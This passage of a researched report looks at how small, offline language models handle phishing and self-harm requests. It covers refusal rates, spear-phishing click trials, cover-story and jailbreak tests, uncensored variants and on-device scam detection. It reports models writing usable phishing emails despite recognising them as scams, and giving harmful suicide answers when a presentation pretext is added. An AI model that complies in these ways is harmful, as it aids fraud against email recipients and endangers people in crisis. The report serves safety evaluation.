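| Vicuna | 13 billion | 97.5% | 98% |

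None of these models has fewer than five billion parameters, but two have smaller versions that did well in general tests of refusal. Phi-3-mini gave harmful answers to 14% of direct requests in one of those tests and 1.4% in the other, while the larger Phi-3 wrote usable phishing emails for 89% of Mishra and colleagues' prompts. Qwen 2.5 shows a similar gap. Model size could explain some of the difference, as could the prompts, many of which disguise their purpose. A request for a phishing email also closely resembles one for a business email, and a model that reliably refuses to discuss weapons may not recognise the phishing request. A developer who wants to prevent fraud shouldn't rely on a general refusal score.

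A model that refuses to write one kind of scam may still write another. Llama 3.1 wrote usable scam text messages about eight times as often as usable scam emails.

At least some of the models could recognise phishing prompts that they failed to refuse. Five of the eight had also labelled the prompts as phishing or legitimate for the researchers. Phi-3 missed fewer than 1% of the phishing prompts in that task, though its own votes had helped decide the reference labels. Mishra and colleagues call this mismatch an enforcement gap. The knowledge needed to refuse was already in the model, but training had not connected it to the model's behaviour when someone asked for the message itself. Phi-3 also wrongly flagged 21% of the legitimate prompts, many of which asked how to recognise a scam, so blocking prompts based on its labels would turn away people trying to protect themselves.

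### How often people click

The highest click rates come from cloud models. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) divided 101 people into four groups to test spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to its recipient. Fully automated emails got 54% of recipients to click, the same as emails by human experts. The rate was 56% when a person checked the automated emails, and 12% for the control emails. The automated system used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to the researchers' summary, *Human study on AI spear phishing campaigns*. With about 25 people in a group, a rate of 54% has a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 72%. The trial therefore can't show that the system equals human experts, but the system clearly outperformed the control emails.

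Czybik and colleagues ran a much larger trial as part of a German university's phishing awareness training. They sent emails to more than 7,700 employees, who had received a general warning beforehand.

| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, adapted from an earlier training email | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by GPT-4o | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalized by local models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
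| Personalized by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The paper's 10.0% figure for the local models is a share of emails sent, not of emails delivered. The paper concludes that personalization almost triples the click rate. Comparing personalized with generic emails is not quite fair, because only employees with public information online could receive a personalized email, while most of the generic emails went to employees without such information. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as how often they read their email.

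The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 employees who did have public information. Averaged over the three levels of available information, 6.8% of these employees clicked on GPT-4o's generic email and 4.9% on an older, human-written template. Among comparable people, emails personalized by local models had a click rate about 1.5 times that of GPT-4o's email and about twice that of the template. Each generic average comes from at most 300 emails and could be off by two or three percentage points. The subject of the emails may also explain part of the remaining difference, since one generic email offered a survey and another a password reset, while the personalized ones often proposed a conference or a collaboration.

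More information about a person didn't make the emails more effective. The click rate was 12.7% for employees with the least public information, 12.1% for the middle group and 6.3% for those with the most. With long profiles, the models tended to paraphrase and use fewer of the concrete details that would have made an email seem personal. People with a large public presence may also be more cautious because they are used to unsolicited invitations. But their click rates for generic emails were only slightly lower than other people's, so caution alone probably doesn't explain the drop.

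The warning probably lowered all the click rates. The university also exempted the emails from its spam filter, but this probably made little difference, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails in a separate check.

These trials show that a local model can write emails that fool a meaningful number of people, but that model had 14 billion parameters and special training, so the trials support only a limited conclusion about small models. The most obvious missing evidence is a trial in which a model of one to four billion parameters writes the messages.

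### What offline use hides from investigators

When someone runs a model offline, the provider has no logs of its use and can't threaten an account ban. The provider also can't connect several people's attempts or notice that one person has asked for the same scam in ten languages.

Much of a phishing campaign remains visible because messages have to reach their victims. Email providers see the sending servers, domain registrars know which lookalike addresses someone has bought, and banks see where the money goes. Czybik and colleagues note that a filter could have relied on the senders' names in their own campaign, even though the text of the emails contained few signs of phishing. They put more weight on limiting the damage after a click, for example by requiring a second login step so that a stolen password isn't enough to get in.

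Offline use therefore affects prevention and research more than it affects criminal investigations. Once a victim reports a scam, police can trace the money without knowing which model wrote the text. A cloud provider can count the attempts it detects, but researchers can't easily count the scams that came from local models. Çetin and colleagues say that no reliable method exists for measuring how many attackers use language models at all.

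Harms that don't involve sending anything to another person are harder to notice. If someone asks an offline model for help with a weapon and never acts, nobody else learns of it. If the person does act, investigators may find the conversation on the device, unless the device's owner has deleted it.

### How much a small model adds

Marginal risk is the harm that a model makes possible beyond what search engines, other models and existing tools already allow. It depends on what the model can do as well as on what it will do. Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* states the relationship clearly: a model's capability sets the upper limit of the threat, and its willingness to comply matters within that limit. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, expresses the same idea as a product:

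effective dangerous capability = score on a test of dangerous knowledge × share of harmful requests answered

The toolkit uses a multiple-choice test about biology for the first factor. Suppose a small model scores 35% and answers 70% of harmful requests, while a large open model scores 80% and answers 10%. (These numbers are invented.)

| Model | Score | Share answered | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
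| Small model | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Large model with its refusals | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Large model without its refusals | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

The small model looks more dangerous than the large one until someone removes the large model's refusals. Multiplying the answer rate by the test score also overstates the small model's danger, because guessing would score 25% on a test with four choices per question. The calculation also treats a 10% answer rate as strong protection, although a persistent user can reword a request until the large model answers.

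#### When poor answers limit the harm

A low score matters most for technical harms, where one wrong step can ruin the result. Wang and colleagues measured repetition, variety and fluency in answers to jailbreaks. They found that some small models, such as the TinyLlama family, wrote repetitive harmful sentences, which they attribute to the models' limited ability to generate text. The measures don't show whether the instructions are correct or complete. Repetition suggests that an answer has little content, but even a clumsy answer can contain the one fact that the user lacked.

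This limit is not reliable for every small model, and the ones that write worst are mostly old. In *LJ-Bench*, for example, Gemma-2B's answers were about as specific as those of larger models once a jailbreak had worked.

Writing a scam message takes hardly any expertise. The message can be short and contain no technical facts, and the phisher can easily delete repetition or generate another version if it reads badly. A small model's limits therefore offer less protection against phishing than against technical crimes. They still seem to offer some, since the smaller models struggled with personalized emails in preliminary tests by Czybik and colleagues. A generic message about a blocked account is easier, and the Open Knowledge demonstrations suggest that even Phi-2 and RedPajama can write something similar.

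#### What a phisher could use instead

Phishing became common without language models, and templates for generic scams have circulated for years. Mishra and colleagues cite a count of more than 1.1 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025. In the university trial, the generic email written by GPT-4o did no better than the one adapted from an old template. For a generic scam, a model may help mainly by translating the message or correcting the grammar of someone who doesn't write the victim's language well.

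Models save the most work on personalization. In the trial, a researcher spent seven minutes on each personalized email, or about 29 minutes per click. The local models took 45 seconds per email, or about seven minutes of computing per click, at a total cost of roughly three cents per email. A skilled person wrote better emails but couldn't have written 3,000 of them in two days.

A phisher who wants that advantage has little reason to choose a small model. At 4.5 bits per weight, a model with 14 billion parameters takes about 8 GB, which fits on many ordinary laptops, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 takes about 4 GB. Both are as private as a smaller model. If a larger model refuses a request, anyone who was able to download it can also download an "uncensored" variant, from which someone has already removed the refusals.

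Some people would use a cloud service instead. GPT-4o answered most of the direct requests in the Kent tests, but many newer models have come out since then, so those results may no longer hold. Cloud models don't always refuse more than open ones. The Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, scored models on how well they resisted requests for antisemitic and dangerous content. Jewish News' *ADL says bots can be tricked into antisemitism* gives scores out of 100 of 84 for Microsoft's open Phi-4, 57 for Google's open Gemma-3, 94 for GPT-4o and 75 for GPT-5. ADL's *The Safety Divide* describes steering the models towards such content, so the scores don't measure how they respond to plain requests.

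A small model therefore probably adds little phishing risk when the user has a laptop and some patience. It adds more when the user has only a phone, gives up easily and worries about leaving a record with a provider. Nobody seems to have measured how many phishers fit that description. Small models with weak refusals would also add more risk if larger open models became much better at refusing phishing requests and uncensored variants became harder to find.

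### Small models that detect scams

The features that make a small model attractive to a phisher also make it useful to a potential victim. A model on a phone can read a private conversation as it happens without sending it to a company. *On-Device AI Against Scams* (Geewax and de Andrés, October 2026) describes a detector that Google DeepMind built with GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency. It looks for scams in private chats and sends no data to the cloud. *GovTech Singapore and Google DeepMind detail on-device Gemma scam detector* (Daws, 2026) reports that the detector is a fine-tuned version of Gemma.

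Some scammers spend days winning a person's trust before they mention money. Legouge (2026), in *Google teste une IA capable de démasquer les escrocs*, describes the Singapore detector as an experimental tool meant to recognise this kind of manipulation. A spam filter that examines one message at a time would have trouble catching such a scam, because each message may look harmless.

No accuracy figures for the detector seem to be public. Google warns in *Use Scam Detection* that its existing Pixel feature for flagging suspicious calls can't detect every scam. False alarms will matter too, because nearly all private chats are innocent and people learn to ignore warnings that are usually wrong. But a missed scam leaves users no worse off than they would be without the detector, unless they have come to trust it too much. This kind of protection also doesn't depend on which model, if any, wrote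 the scam.

### Why self-harm is a different problem

A safeguard that a determined attacker would bypass in minutes could still work well for a user in distress, who is also the possible victim and probably has little interest in removing a filter. This user may not know what they want from the conversation. They may ask about suicide methods but also want someone to notice how bad things are. A phisher, by contrast, wants the model to comply and will look for another one if it refuses.

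A model that refuses can still respond badly to someone who discloses suicidal thoughts. A person who receives one stock sentence declining to help may conclude that nobody wants to hear about it, yet that reply and a supportive one count the same in the attack success rate.

A model's ignorance limits the damage it can do in a technical crime, but can cause damage in a conversation about suicide. A weak model may miss an indirect hint, agree with a hopeless statement because agreement is the most likely continuation, or reply cheerfully to a farewell. None of these failures requires dangerous knowledge, and a filter that looks for instructions wouldn't catch them.

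The marginal risk is also harder to estimate than in phishing, because comparing the model with a search engine accounts only for the information it gives. Dangerous information about suicide is available elsewhere, but a chatbot can also reply to the person, draw on what they said earlier and continue the conversation all night. That conversation could support them or deepen their despair.

### Tests on suicide and self-harm prompts

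The most direct evidence about small models comes from Nakka and colleagues, whose screenshots show Phi-2 and RedPajama giving dangerous answers to plain requests about self-harm. In their larger test with the Do-Not-Answer prompts, the phone versions of both models gave harmful answers in all five areas of risk, one of which includes people in a mental health crisis. Gemma-2B's harmful answers were mostly in other areas. All three models are old, two have no known refusal training, and the test used single questions, so the results are weak evidence of how a current small model would handle a conversation with someone in distress.

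*Between Help and Harm* (2025) tested five models on prompts that resemble messages from people in a mental health crisis. Llama 4 Scout, the only model the study labels open-weight, gave a larger share of inappropriate responses than the closed models, especially on self-harm, suicidal thoughts and violent thoughts. Llama 4 Scout has about 109 billion parameters in total, too many for a phone, and one model can't represent all open models. The closed models were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano, which are compact versions of larger models but run in OpenAI's cloud. Their better results suggest that a compact model might handle such prompts well if its maker trains it to.

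*Beyond Simulations* (2026) compared three GPT-5 models with Ash, an app designed for mental health support. One test measured how often each system directly answered 30 questions related to suicide. GPT-5.1 did so 68% of the time on average, GPT-5.2 60%, and GPT-5 54%. Ash did so less often. GPT-5.1's median was 87%, well above the average, because it answered most questions directly nearly every time and a few rarely. A direct answer isn't always harmful, since some questions about suicide are factual and carry little risk. The study also compared directness with clinicians' ratings of the risk.

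In another test, the researchers added a sentence claiming that the request was for a presentation.

| System | Harmful answers on suicide and self-harm, with the added sentence |
|---|---|
| Ash | 10% |
| GPT-5 | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54% |

A cover story this simple is hardly a jailbreak in the technical sense, and a person hiding their distress might well use one. The results also show that a newer version isn't always safer, since GPT-5.1 did much worse than GPT-5. All of this evidence comes from cloud systems, so it shows what researchers could measure on a phone, but not how a small model would score or what effect quantization would have. In other tests, quantization shifted refusals in different directions.

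The tests of small models on direct requests use single questions, so they also leave out long conversations, in which even ChatGPT's safety behaviour can weaken. A person who talks to an offline model every night would have conversations of this kind.

### Crisis referral without a connection

An offline app can still tell someone where to find help. The simplest design uses a small classifier to check for signs of suicidal thoughts and displays a fixed card with a crisis line. The app, not the language model, should supply the card, because a small model can output a made-up or outdated telephone number. The United States, for example, introduced 988 as its crisis line number in 2022, and the previous number still appears in plenty of older text. The app also needs the user's country and occasional updates to keep its list correct. On a phone with a mobile signal, the person can then call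 without an internet connection.

Mistakes do less harm here than in a filter that blocks prompts. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages show a risk of suicide, and the classifier detects 90 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The app would show about 1,090 cards, and only about one in 12 would appear with a message that showed a risk. A filter that blocked all the flagged messages would be very annoying. Users who are shown a card by mistake still get their answer, although people who see the card too often may stop reading it. The developer could reduce that problem by showing it at most once a day.

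The model still needs to answer well after the card appears, because it continues the conversation and can give dangerous details or respond coldly. A developer could pass the classifier's warning to the model as an instruction to respond supportively, but such reminders hardly helped the small models with the weakest refusals. For those models, a fixed supportive message written with clinicians may be safer than anything they would generate, though a person who wanted to talk would get a message that plainly wasn't written for them.

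An offline app also has no staff who could alert a trusted contact, as OpenAI's can. It could call or text a chosen friend, but only if the user agreed at that moment or the app relied on a classifier whose alarms are usually false.

### Privacy and the lack of incident records

Privacy is valuable to someone in distress. People often hide suicidal thoughts because they fear judgement, a hospital stay or trouble at work, and they may tell a program on their own phone what they wouldn't tell a doctor. If they would otherwise tell no one, a private conversation that ends with a crisis line number could be a step towards help. An app that secretly reported such conversations would drive away the people it was meant to protect.

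The same privacy can keep a person isolated. Nobody sees the conversations getting darker, and an app that is always available may replace a friend who would have noticed. Which effect is stronger probably varies by person, and it depends heavily on how the model responds. This is a reason to test small models' answers carefully before release, because nobody can check them afterwards.

Cloud providers can at least estimate the size of the problem. In October 2025, OpenAI said about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Families who have sued over deaths they link to chatbots have quoted saved conversations in their complaints. These records are incomplete, and they are hard to interpret because a person in crisis may talk to a chatbot that didn't cause the crisis. But they let researchers, courts and the companies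 see what the model said.

Offline models produce no comparable record. If an on-device model gave someone dangerous advice, the only copy of the conversation might be on a locked phone, and relatives might not know the app existed. A coroner who found the chat would have no obvious place to report it, because the model's weights, its quantized version and the app may all come from different developers. The absence of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that small models are safe in this respect, though it is not evidence that they have caused deaths.

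An app could narrow this gap without monitoring anyone by letting users, or relatives with access to the phone, send the developer a chosen conversation and the exact name of the model file. Few people in distress would do this at the time, but some might after recovering. Even a small collection of real conversations would give developers better test material than prompts they had made up.
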